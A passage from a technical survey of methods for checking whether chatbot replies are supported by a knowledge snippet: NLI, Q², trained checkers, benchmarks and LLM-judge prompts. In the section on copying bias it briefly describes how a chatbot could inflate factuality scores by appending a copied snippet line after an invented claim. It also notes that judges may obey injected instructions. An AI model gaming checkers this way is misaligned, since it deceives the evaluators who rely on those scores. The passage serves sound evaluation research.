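Each sentence gets the score of the chunk that supports it best, and the reply gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. Splitting the pecan pie reply into sentences separates "Oh thats interesting!" from the rest, but the declaration of love stays with the list of accompaniments because the speaker joined them with a comma.

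Splitting the snippet can also cause errors, because a claim may depend on facts in different chunks. Suppose one chunk says that Space Jam is the highest-grossing basketball film and another says that it came out in 1996. Neither alone supports the reply "The highest-grossing basketball film came out in 1996". Godbole and Jia (2025) measured this effect in *Verify with Caution* by giving 500-token chunks to Bespoke-7B, a checker that can read long documents. It accepted claims 6 percent less often on average. When a claim's words were spread over several chunks, more than 10 percent of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported in 8 of 11 datasets. Most dialogue snippets would fit in one such chunk, so this problem mainly affects chatbots that receive whole documents.

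Pronouns are more common in dialogue. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) found at least one in 42.1 percent of the replies in DialFact, the fact-checking dataset. An NLI model that sees only the snippet and reply A can't resolve "that one". Adding the conversation to the premise would supply the name, but it would also make whatever the user said count as evidence. It is safer to use the conversation to rewrite the reply, then test the new version against the snippet alone.

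Rewriting a reply incorrectly is worse than leaving it unchanged. If the user has mentioned both Hoosiers and Space Jam and the software picks Hoosiers, reply A becomes a contradiction. Park and Zubiaga cite work by Chamoun and colleagues in which replacing pronouns raised the share of relevant documents found from 56.9 to 67.0 percent but lowered the accuracy of the final verdicts from 44.1 to 42.7 percent.

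Their own method accepts a rewrite only if it means the same as the original reply in its conversation. It runs NLI in both directions between the rewrite and the original with its conversation, and calculates

0.4e + 0.2s + 0.4(1 − c)

where e is the lower of the two entailment probabilities, c is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and s is the embedding similarity between the rewrite and the original reply. For verification, the rewrite must score at least 0.70, and otherwise the checker uses the original words. Park and Zubiaga report that this improved both retrieval and verdicts on DialFact, especially for supported replies. *VISTA* (2025), which splits replies into separate claims, also got better results when it used the conversation both to extract the claims and to check them.

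### Questions and answers

If a snippet supports a reply, a question about the reply should have the same answer in both texts. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q2*, built a checker on this idea, usually written Q². It works in five steps:

1. **Find the phrases to test.** Software marks the named entities and noun phrases in the reply.
2. **Write questions.** For each phrase, a language model writes questions to which that phrase is the answer.
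3. **Filter the questions.** A question-answering model answers each question from the reply itself. Q² discards the question if the answer isn't exactly the phrase it started from, or if the question is about "I" or "you" or mentions "my" or "your".
4. **Ask the snippet.** The same model looks for an answer in the snippet, and can return "no answer".
5. **Compare the answers.** Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. For anything else, an NLI model takes the question with the snippet's answer as premise and the question with the reply's answer as hypothesis. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral result gets the word-overlap F1 of the two answers.

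Q² scores a reply by averaging the scores for all the questions. Because it compares answers with NLI, "LA" can match "Los Angeles" even though they share no words. If no question passes the filter, Q² applies NLI to the whole reply instead and gives 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

For reply B, Q² would probably generate the question "When was Space Jam released?" The reply's answer is 1986 and the snippet's is 1996, so this question scores 0. Q² would also generate "What was released in 1986?", which scores 0 because the snippet contains no answer. But if the question-answering model returns "Space Jam" despite the wrong year, the second question scores 1 and the reply averages 0.5. Averaging can therefore hide an error that would show up in the minimum score, which is still 0.

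The table compares the three methods on all five replies. The overlap scores are exact, and the other two columns show what those methods should return if their components work as intended.

| Reply | Correct verdict | Overlap F1 | NLI label | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No hoops movie has ever earned more than that one" | Supported | 0 | Entailment, if the checker resolves "that one" | 0 (?) |
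| B: "Space Jam was released in 1986" | Contradicted | 0.47 | Contradiction | 0 |
| C: "Michael Jordan plays himself in Space Jam" | Unverifiable | 0.33 | Neutral | 0 |
| D: "I loved it as a kid" | Unverifiable (?) | 0 | Neutral | 0.5, from the fallback |
| E: "That's interesting, tell me more" | Asserts nothing | 0 | Neutral | 0.5, from the fallback |

Reply A is hard for Q² to check because the snippet doesn't answer the natural question, "What has ever earned more than that one?" If the filter discards that question, the result depends on NLI.

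To test Q², three of its authors labelled replies that two chatbots had produced for Wizard of Wikipedia. They read each chatbot's replies until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent ones, choosing challenging examples of inconsistency and skipping consistent replies that were only chit-chat. They then labelled the other chatbot's reply in each of those conversations, which gave 1,088 replies in all. Their agreement on a sample of 100 was 0.85, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

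Honovich and colleagues counted replies scoring 0.5 or below as inconsistent. With this threshold, Q² classified 77.3 percent of replies correctly, in a sample where guessing would be right half the time. Without its NLI step, it classified 73.1 percent correctly. NLI on whole replies classified only 65.3 percent correctly because it rejected more than half of the consistent ones.

They also tested whether each method could rank chatbots. They simulated five systems by drawing replies so that 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent were inconsistent, scored each system, and compared the ranking with the true one. After 1,000 repetitions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.98 for Q², 0.92 for NLI, 0.88 for word overlap and 0.85 for BERTScore. BLEU reached only 0.31. (On the Topical-Chat ratings of use, Q² had a correlation of 0.46.)

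Ranking systems is much easier than judging single replies, because a metric's errors partly cancel out over hundreds of replies. The simulated systems also differed only in their share of inconsistent replies, while real chatbots differ in style too. A chatbot that paraphrases more would score lower on word overlap without making more mistakes.

The test data make Q² look more reliable than it would be on ordinary dialogue, because they contain little small talk. About 20 percent of randomly chosen replies yielded no valid question, compared with 6 to 8 percent of those selected for the test data. Personal remarks also cause errors when the filter misses them. In one conversation, a chatbot said "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", and the snippet supported the second sentence. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer,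 and found a different answer in the snippet.

Q² does, however, produce a question and two answers that a developer can read to see what went wrong. In another example, the snippet describes the giant panda as "a conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the chatbot's reply was that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Almost every word of that claim matches the snippet. Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?", found the answer "conservation" in the snippet, and scored the chatbot's answer 0.

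Kang and colleagues reverse the procedure in their KQA measure. They take questions from a database of facts and have a model answer them from the conversation and the reply. The answers show whether the reply contains the right fact, but a reply that includes the right fact alongside two invented ones would still pass. KQA therefore measures whether the reply uses the knowledge accurately more than whether the knowledge supports the whole reply.

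### Classifiers trained on altered replies

A classifier can also learn the task directly from examples of supported and unsupported replies. Because human labels are expensive, researchers have made unsupported examples by altering supported ones. For example, software can take the reply "Space Jam was released in 1996" and change the year, insert "not", or pair the reply with an unrelated snippet, such as one about Gouda cheese.

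Santhanam and colleagues made Conv-FEVER from 68,957 Wizard of Wikipedia replies, creating 137,914 inconsistent examples by random pairing, 107,845 by negation and 73,178 by swapping names, dates and other entities. According to the snippet in one pair, restrictions on commercial use of the internet ended in 1995. Negation changed the reply to say that the restrictions "weren't lifted", and an entity swap changed the snippet's date to 1971.

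As the previous section described, the resulting classifier caught only 4.6 percent of inconsistent replies. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 7 of 584 replies, 6 of them correctly. It had probably learned to recognise the alterations used to create its inconsistent training examples, such as an unexpected "not" or a change of subject, which are rare in the mistakes a chatbot makes when it has a relevant snippet. A shortage of inconsistent training examples can't be the cause, because they outnumbered the consistent ones by more than four to one.

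Some of the examples also had the wrong label. One type of entity swap changed a name in the conversation but left the snippet and the reply unchanged. A snippet that supported the reply before the swap therefore still supported it afterwards, but the example was labelled inconsistent.

Dziri and colleagues tried to make more realistic errors for BEGIN-Adversarial, a set of about 8,000 examples. They altered the snippet by swapping its subject and object or by replacing verbs or names, had GPT-2 write a reply from the altered version, and paired that reply with the original snippet. The reply is fluent and in a chatbot's own style, but the original snippet doesn't support it. They also negated replies, replaced adjectives with their opposites, and added off-topic replies. The off-topic replies came from other conversations that had started from the same topic, which makes them harder to spot.

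For the supported examples, Dziri and colleagues kept human replies that had no first-person pronouns and took at least 25 percent of their words from the snippet. This rule removes chit-chat, but it also excludes paraphrases like reply A. A classifier trained on these examples may therefore learn that support requires shared words.

### BEGIN's test of eight metrics

Dziri and colleagues used the BEGIN replies to test three measures of word overlap, three of embedding similarity, Q² and a group of NLI-style classifiers. As of 2022, these checks performed poorly.

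The best classifier at sorting replies into BEGIN's three categories was a T5 model trained on BEGIN-Adversarial, with a macro-F1 of 45.9 out of 100. A classifier that labeled every reply unattributable would get about 27. The same T5 model trained on MNLI got 34.6, but the comparison is unfair to it. Its "neutral" label was counted as "generic", so it was marked wrong when it correctly labeled a reply with an invented fact as neutral. The version trained on BEGIN-Adversarial scored low even without this handicap.

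The other seven metrics give scores instead of labels. Dziri and colleagues divided the replies into three groups by the average length of the passages copied from the snippet. On every metric, including the embedding measures and Q², unsupported replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. The Space Jam replies show how this happens with word overlap. Among the paraphrases, only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported replies.

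Scores were also lower on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, which have longer snippets than Wizard of Wikipedia. On those two corpora, supported replies scored nearly the same as unsupported ones.

Longer snippets lower overlap F1 by arithmetic alone, which explains much of the drop in that metric. A 20-word reply whose words all come from a 27-word snippet, the average length in Wizard of Wikipedia, scores 40/47, or 0.85. With a 271-word snippet, the average for Topical-Chat in BEGIN, it scores 40/291, or 0.14. Using precision alone, the share of the reply's words that occur in the snippet, would remove this effect. The results don't prove that length was the cause, because the other metrics depend on it less directly and the three corpora differ in other ways, including subject and how closely people kept to the text.

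Finally, the overlap and embedding measures typically gave generic replies lower scores than unsupported ones, so a chatbot that admitted ignorance would score lower than one that made something up. Q² gave both groups about the same scores.

### Small trained checkers since 2022

Language models can now write the training examples, which gives more varied errors than negating sentences or swapping names. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite 86,024 web documents in 18 styles and then write one claim for each. Half of the claims followed from their documents, a quarter contradicted them and a quarter added outside information.

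They also wanted the checker to justify its verdicts. They collected justifications from a large model and a very small one, and kept a pair only if the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models preferred its answer. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to favour the large model's answers.

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have checked against documents. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch, so guessing scores 50. The table combines results from Bergeron and colleagues with more recent ones from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count indicates its size.

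| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5 |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, without HalluGuard's training | 4 billion | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | Not public | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Not public | 75.9 |

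Small checkers can therefore match large general models from 2024. But HalluGuard's elaborate training added only 1.9 points, and MiniCheck-7B, which was already near the top of the leaderboard in January 2025, is 0.4 points behind the 9-billion-parameter model of November 2026. Differences this small may be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson's 95 percent interval for their own system, which combines several models, was about two points wide. The data may also limit progress, since every competent model scores about 60 on ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets.

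Models with similar accuracy can flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared Bespoke-7B, a MiniCheck model, with GPT-4 Turbo, whose balanced accuracy was about one point lower. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

Newer checkers also give more detail. According to *RAGognizer* (2026), LettuceDetect labels individual tokens, whereas MiniCheck and Granite Guardian give one verdict for the whole response. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains a model to identify the evidence and name the type of error. This is hard even for large models. In the paper's test with six error types and a "no error" category, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a balanced accuracy of 53.1 percent.

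#### Copying and paraphrase

Checkers are still biased towards copied words. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appeared in the document. They tested three MiniCheck models and two GPT models, and all five showed the bias. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when they were paraphrased.

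Results from Hobbs and Hinson fit this pattern. They tested two unnamed fast commercial models on their own. On a dataset of summaries that are mostly right but may contain a wrong detail, the better model accepted 97 percent of the supported summaries but caught only 21 of 57 unsupported ones. On another dataset, whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily, the same model accepted only 77 percent of the supported claims.

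Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, show how a system could exploit such a bias. They added a random source sentence to the end of summaries that contained errors. Most of the checkers they tested, including MiniCheck and an NLI checker called SummaC, then gave higher scores, and the increase was often as large as the one from correcting the error. A chatbot could raise its scores in the same way by copying a line of the snippet after an invented claim. Checking each sentence separately and taking the lowest score would prevent this.

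They also found that MiniCheck was sensitive to harmless rewording. Its score often fell when a summary said that someone "did not realize" their test was not on a certain day, instead of saying that they mistakenly believed it was.

#### Long snippets and small talk

Long texts are less of a problem than they were in BEGIN. The better commercial model that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a balanced accuracy of 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on those of 800 words or more. The decline is modest for a much wider range of lengths than BEGIN's, and some of it may come from differences between the datasets in each length group.

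There is less evidence about generic replies. LLM-AggreFact consists of claims from summaries, answers, Wikipedia and similar sources, so it contains little of the small talk that caused problems in BEGIN. LettuceDetect's many false alarms on the legal chatbot suggest that these problems remain. A checker's leaderboard score may therefore not carry over to open-ended conversation.

### When a cheap check is worth running

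People can use a cheap checker to choose which replies to read. RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, has 16,371 test claims, of which 1,269 are unsupported. At the rates Hobbs and Hinson report, the better commercial model would flag about 2,100 claims, and just under half of those would be unsupported. That is too many false alarms to block replies automatically, but someone who reviewed only the flagged claims would read 13 percent of the total and find 79 percent of the unsupported ones.

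A system can clear easy cases with faster models and send only the rest to a slower one. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted a claim without running its third and slowest model when both commercial models were highly confident that the claim was supported. This settled 20 percent of all claims, and 98.7 percent of those verdicts were right. The share was small because they had tuned the system for accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson are both founders of the company that sells the system, but they have published its verdicts on every claim.

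Small models also suit companies that must keep data on their own computers, which Bergeron and colleagues give as a reason for building HalluGuard. NLI models can run without a graphics processor, and *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests some of them on question answering, dialogue and summaries.

Speed matters most if the check has to run while the chatbot is still writing. *PrefixNLI* (2025) tests such checks on unfinished texts. A MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters had an F1 of 72.9 for unfaithful text on one dataset but only 33.3 on another. The paper's own model, trained on unfinished texts, reached 78.1 and 47.6. Its results on the second dataset are still too unreliable for stopping a reply halfway.

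Simple rules also need testing. Comparing the numbers in a reply with those in its snippet would catch the wrong year in reply B. Hobbs and Hinson's system included such a rule, and where it determined the verdict, it caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

Word overlap can't show whether a single reply is supported by its snippet, but it is a quick way to notice that a new version of a chatbot has started to copy its snippets or ignore them. Comparing the new version with the old one is fair only if both answer the same messages from the same snippets.

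Godbole and Jia advise checking any of these methods against human labels before applying it to a new kind of text. For a chatbot, the labelled sample should include close paraphrases, copied sentences with one wrong detail, and small talk, because checkers that use little compute fail most often on these replies.

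## Language models as judges

A small trained checker learns what counts as support from its training data. Whoever writes a language model judge's prompt can instead define support in ordinary language, with rules for pronouns, opinions and small talk, so the judge's verdicts depend heavily on the prompt.

### What a judge needs to see

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had language models judge the same texts with and without the source document. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 56.5–58.7% without the document (guessing scores 50%) to 77.5–79.5% with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, so paying for a more expensive judge doesn't make up for leaving out the snippet.

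In one of their examples, from RAGTruth, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages didn't give the answer. A judge that saw only the reply flagged no error in three runs. When it was also given the passages, its output cited a price range per square foot in one of them. Replying that the passages don't contain the answer can therefore be an error, because it is a claim about the passages.

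Extra text can also make a judge worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries against the article, it wrongly flagged 31 percent of the correct sentences. This rose to 70 percent when the prompt also included a good human-written summary, probably because the model flagged anything that summary had left out. On questions with a single correct answer, adding that answer helped. Dialogue is more like summarisation because many different replies are acceptable, so leaving the gold reply out of the prompt is safer.

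The table lists what a judge prompt for dialogue needs besides the reply itself.

| Part of the prompt | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | The judge can't tell what "that one" refers to, and may flag an email address that the user supplied |
| The snippet | The judge relies on memory, so it may pass reply C, which is true, and fail reply A, which is out of date |
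| A definition of support | The judge may rate truth, helpfulness or use of the snippet, and pass reply B because it mentions the release date |
| A rule for opinions | Different judges give reply D different labels |
| A rule for generic replies | Reply E counts as supported in one run and unverifiable in the next |
| An output format | Software can't reliably extract the verdict, and nobody can see what evidence the judge relied on |

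Some evidence suggests that the source and the requirements help a judge in different ways. In an experiment on 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge the source accounted for the whole increase in errors found. Stating the requirements produced the largest fall in false alarms, 3.59 fewer per error-free answer. They arrived at this breakdown after their original prediction failed, so it needs to be replicated. In another experiment, they numbered the source's sentences and made the judge cite one for each complaint, which reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

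### A model prompt

This invented prompt includes all of these parts. The conversation, snippet and reply would follow it.

> You will receive a conversation, a snippet and the chatbot's next reply. Check the reply against the snippet.
>
> 1. List everything the reply asserts. Write each assertion as a sentence that makes sense alone, using the conversation to replace words such as "it" and "that one".
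> 2. Treat the snippet as true, even if you think it is wrong or out of date, and use no outside knowledge. Believe users about themselves and their own affairs. Nothing else in the conversation counts as evidence.
> 3. For each assertion, copy the words that settle it, or write "none". Then choose a label: SUPPORTED if the assertion follows from those words, CONTRADICTED if they rule it out, or UNVERIFIABLE if nothing settles it.
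> 4. If the chatbot claims an opinion, feeling or experience of its own, use the label PERSONAL instead.
> 5. Greetings, acknowledgements and questions assert nothing unless they convey a fact. If the reply says the snippet lacks some information, search the whole snippet for it. Use SUPPORTED if the information is missing and CONTRADICTED if it is there.
> 6. Return a JSON list with the fields "assertion", "evidence" and "label", in that order. If the reply asserts nothing, return an empty list.

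A judge that follows these rules should return the following for the five Space Jam replies.

| Reply | Assertion | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No basketball film has ever earned more than Space Jam | "the highest-grossing basketball film" | SUPPORTED |
| B | Space Jam was released in 1986 | "released in 1996" | CONTRADICTED |
| C | Michael Jordan plays himself in Space Jam | None | UNVERIFIABLE |
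| D | The chatbot loved Space Jam as a child | None | PERSONAL |
| E | Empty list | | |

Ordinary code can then compute the verdict for the whole reply. If any assertion is contradicted, the reply is contradicted. Otherwise, if any assertion is unverifiable, the reply is unverifiable. An evaluator can count PERSONAL replies separately. The label comes last so that the language model, which writes from left to right, can take the evidence into account when choosing it.

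The first version of a prompt usually leaves some cases unclear, and *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) describes a way to find them. The benchmark tests models that take audio as input, and its judge prompt defines "unsupported" and "grounded" in separate clauses. The researchers ran the judge on replies that people had labelled, looked at the disagreements, and revised any rule that excluded supported replies or let unsupported claims through. They also put three grounded and three hallucinated examples in the prompt. Anyone using this method should test the final prompt on new replies, because it will do unusually well on the ones used to revise it.

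### A single score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a judge that scores each text. Its prompt describes the task and gives a criterion with a scale, such as 1 to 5. The model first uses these to write a list of evaluation steps, which then becomes part of the prompt. The prompt ends with a form that has a blank for the score. For dialogue, the judge also gets the conversation, the reply, and the fact the reply was meant to draw on.

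Liu and colleagues noticed that models tend to give most texts the same score and almost always choose whole numbers, which leaves many ties. G-Eval breaks the ties by using the probability the model assigns to each possible score:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two replies is 4. For the first reply, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, so the weighted average is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. For the second, they are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, which gives 3.7. The judge would have written "4" both times, but the weighted average ranks the first reply higher.

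GPT-4's output probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it score each text 20 times and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability. In the example, 20 samples would give the first reply's score a standard error of about 0.13, which is usually small enough to distinguish 4.2 from 3.7, but not from 4.1.

The refinements helped only a little on factual consistency. In a test on news summaries, GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.507 with the full method, 0.501 without the weighting and 0.493 without the evaluation steps. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.361 to 0.386.

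A weighted score is a poor measure of support. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 gives a score of 3, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 3. The score also doesn't distinguish a contradicted reply, like B, from an unverifiable one, like C. If the model's probabilities are available, the probability of the label SUPPORTED is easier to interpret.

### Splitting the reply into claims

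Another design has the judge list the claims in a reply, label each one, and calculate

supported share = supported claims / all claims

FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues in 2023, popularized this approach for long texts. The list of labelled claims is useful because it lets a developer see which claim failed. The share of supported claims is less reliable because it depends on how finely the judge divides the reply. "Space Jam, a basketball film, was released in 1986" scores 0 as a single claim, 0.5 if the judge separates the genre from the date, and 0.67 if it also lists "Space Jam is a film". Requiring every claim to be supported avoids this problem. Reply E has no claims, so its share is 0/0 and needs a separate rule.

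#### How dialogue breaks the method

Claim splitting works best on text whose sentences make sense on their own, such as an encyclopedia article. In dialogue, part of a claim is often in the other person's message. If the judge copies reply A as the claim "No hoops movie has ever earned more than that one" and checks it without the conversation, it can't tell which movie "that one" refers to. It must then call the claim unverifiable or guess, as a rater would.

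Short answers lose even more meaning when read without the question. Suppose a user asks whether Space Jam is the highest-grossing sports film, and the chatbot answers, "It is." That answer has no content to check until it is combined with the question to give "Space Jam is the highest-grossing sports film", which is unverifiable because the snippet mentions only basketball films.

Splitting a reply into separate claims can also drop the link between them. The snippet supports both claims in "Space Jam came out in 1996, so it is the highest-grossing basketball film", but it doesn't support the inference from the first to the second.

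The model prompt has the judge rewrite each claim to resolve its referents before checking it. If one call splits the reply and another checks the claims, the first call needs the conversation, and the second should get the original reply along with the rewritten claims. The rewrites can still be wrong, so developers should read a sample of them.

#### Claims compared with whole answers

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested whether splitting an answer into claims improves LLM judges' verdicts. The judges compared an answer with a reference and labelled it supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt had them split the answer, and the other had them assess it as a whole using a list of criteria.

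The test used 200 questions from TruthfulQA and 200 from ASQA, with two answers to each question. One answer was always a copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, the other answer was wrong, typically a common misconception. For ASQA, the other answer gave only half of the reference's answers, so the correct label was "partially supported". The table shows the percentage of labels that were correct.

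| Judge | Misconceptions, by claim | Misconceptions, as a whole | Omissions, by claim | Omissions, as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 56.5 | 72.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 55.0 | 69.8 |

Splitting did slightly better on misconceptions. It did much worse on omissions, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what the answer left out. Omissions don't matter for groundedness, since a good reply may use only one fact from its snippet, so splitting's advantage on misconceptions is more relevant. But the supported answers were exact copies of the reference, so the test doesn't show how either method handles paraphrase. It also didn't include dialogue.

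Zhang also had three of the judges split the reference into parts and check whether the answer covered each one. Accuracy on omissions rose to 97.5 percent for Opus 4.6, 93.3 percent for GPT-4.1 and 86.8 percent for Gemini Flash Lite. Applied to a knowledge snippet, this method would measure how much of the snippet the reply covers, which is closer to whether the reply uses the snippet than to whether the snippet supports the reply.

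### Yes/no checklists

A checklist divides the criterion into questions instead of dividing the reply into claims. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, build one in three stages:

1. **Define the dimensions.** People choose what to evaluate, such as consistency, and break it into narrower parts. When the researchers left this to a language model, it mixed up different qualities.
2. **Write the questions.** People write a question for each part, so that "yes" always means better. GPT-4o adds variations and more specific versions, then removes questions that are redundant or off the subject.
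3. **Answer them.** The judge answers "yes" or "no" to each question, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. For example, 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

BinEval, which Cho, Chawla and colleagues introduced in *Ask, don’t judge* in June 2026, automates more of this. A general-purpose prompt turns the description of the task into a list of requirements, and then turns each requirement into yes/no questions. The judge answers each question independently, whereas CheckEval puts related questions in one prompt to save money. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, the score for dimension d is

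S_d(x, y) = (1/|Q_d|) × Σ f(x, y, q), summed over the questions q in Q_d

Here x is the input (for dialogue, the conversation and the snippet), y is the reply, and Q_d is the set of questions for that dimension. The function f is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The overall score is the average of f over all N questions, so dimensions with more questions influence it more. BinEval converts a score S to a scale from a to b with S × (b − a) + a, so 0.75 becomes 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

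Averaging creates a problem for support. Take a checklist with four questions, where the answer is "yes" if the reply contains nothing of that kind:

- Does the snippet confirm every date and number?
- Does the snippet confirm every statement about a person?
- Does the snippet confirm every comparison?
- Is the reply free of personal experiences?

Replies A and E get four "yes" answers and score 1. Reply B fails only the first question, C only the second and D only the fourth, so all three score 0.75, or 4 out of 5. A wrong date, a true addition and an invented childhood therefore get the same fairly high score. With 20 questions, a reply that failed one would still score 0.95. The individual answers show what went wrong, so an evaluator can count any "no" as a failure, or treat questions about facts as mandatory and report the others separately.

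*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) replaces the average with a trained model that predicts the overall judgement from the answers. Such a model could learn that one factual error outweighs several minor strengths. It also gives a measure of confidence, such as a calibrated probability, and shows which questions influenced the result, but it needs training examples with known verdicts.

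### Tests against labels of support

*HalluDial* was an early large test of judges on dialogue. Its 146,856 examples came from 4,094 FaithDial conversations. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, wrote 91,785 replies from the snippets and conversations, and GPT-4 labelled 21,706 of them as hallucinated. GPT-4 also wrote 36,714 hallucinated replies on purpose, and FaithDial supplied 18,357 faithful replies.

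| Judge | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| HalluJudge, trained on HalluDial | 84.9 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 76.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 60.2 |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 more than accuracy. The November 2023 version created most of the labels, yet it scored only 76.4 when it judged the replies again. When it labelled them, it was also given a faithful reply to the same message and three worked examples. HalluJudge's lead shows that it learned GPT-4's labelling well, including any mistakes.

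More recent tests use human labels, but few include dialogue. The table shows the balanced accuracy that Kumar and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Flash on different kinds of text.

| Text | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions (HaluEval) | 64.5 | 85.2 |
| News summaries (FRANK) | 56.5 | 76.9 |
| Summaries of long documents | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| Dialogue (HaluEval) | 61.4 | 63.9 |

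The judge did poorly on dialogue, and the source barely helped. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't use a source of that length. This is plausible for long documents, but the source for a HaluEval dialogue is usually just a few short facts. The judge may have flagged opinions and small talk in replies that the dataset counts as correct, or some of the labels may be wrong. Either way, a judge's results on summaries or answers are a poor guide to its results on conversations.

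Judges do even worse when they have to mark the exact words that are wrong. On RAGTruth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged between 25 and 57 percent of the text in answers that contained no errors, even when given the source. The prompt asked for a list of defects, which may have led them to flag correct text.

When a judge disagrees with a label, the judge is sometimes right. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed summaries from two collections where Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the original label. The reviewers agreed with each other 83 to 87 percent of the time, and the paper concludes that a single round of human labelling may not be enough for such ambiguous cases. However, this kind of review can make the judge look more accurate than it is, because nobody rechecks the cases where the judge and the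 label made the same mistake.

### Known faults and their remedies

#### Filling gaps from memory

A judge model may use information about the film from its training data to accept the claim in Reply C, even though the snippet never mentions Jordan. GPT-4o often made this kind of mistake in the InteGround tests.

A judge can also rely on its memory instead of the text it receives. Lee and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong reference answers and tried several prompts to make GPT-4o follow the reference. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost on science questions when the reference was wrong.

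| Prompt | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Stronger instructions | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, sampled several times | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Stronger instructions helped in both cases, but not enough. Asking for reasoning made the results worse when the reference was absurd, apparently because it let the model argue more from what it knew. Losses were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, so a film's release year is a hard test. Switching models helped far more than any prompt, and GPT-5 lost less than three points.

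Asking the judge for a quotation makes the fault easier to catch. The judge can't quote anything relevant for reply C, and software can check that the quoted words occur in the snippet. Kumar and colleagues tested citations only for complaints, so the benefit for claims the judge accepts is still unmeasured.

*Task Matters* warns that making a model follow its context more closely may make it more vulnerable to prompt injection. For a judge, that would mean obeying instructions hidden in a web page or a reply.

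#### Fluent errors

A judge that assesses a reply as a whole can wrongly accept one that is smooth and confident. On the misconceptions in Zhang's study, splitting the answer into claims gave better results on 12 questions and worse on none for each of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Paraphrase alone doesn't seem to make judges lenient, since the GPT models that Godbole and Jia tested were biased towards copied words.

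#### Wording and scale

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's judgments. When Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check answers without any source, it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the correct ones. When they added the question, it flagged 54 percent, perhaps because it then compared them with its own answers. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

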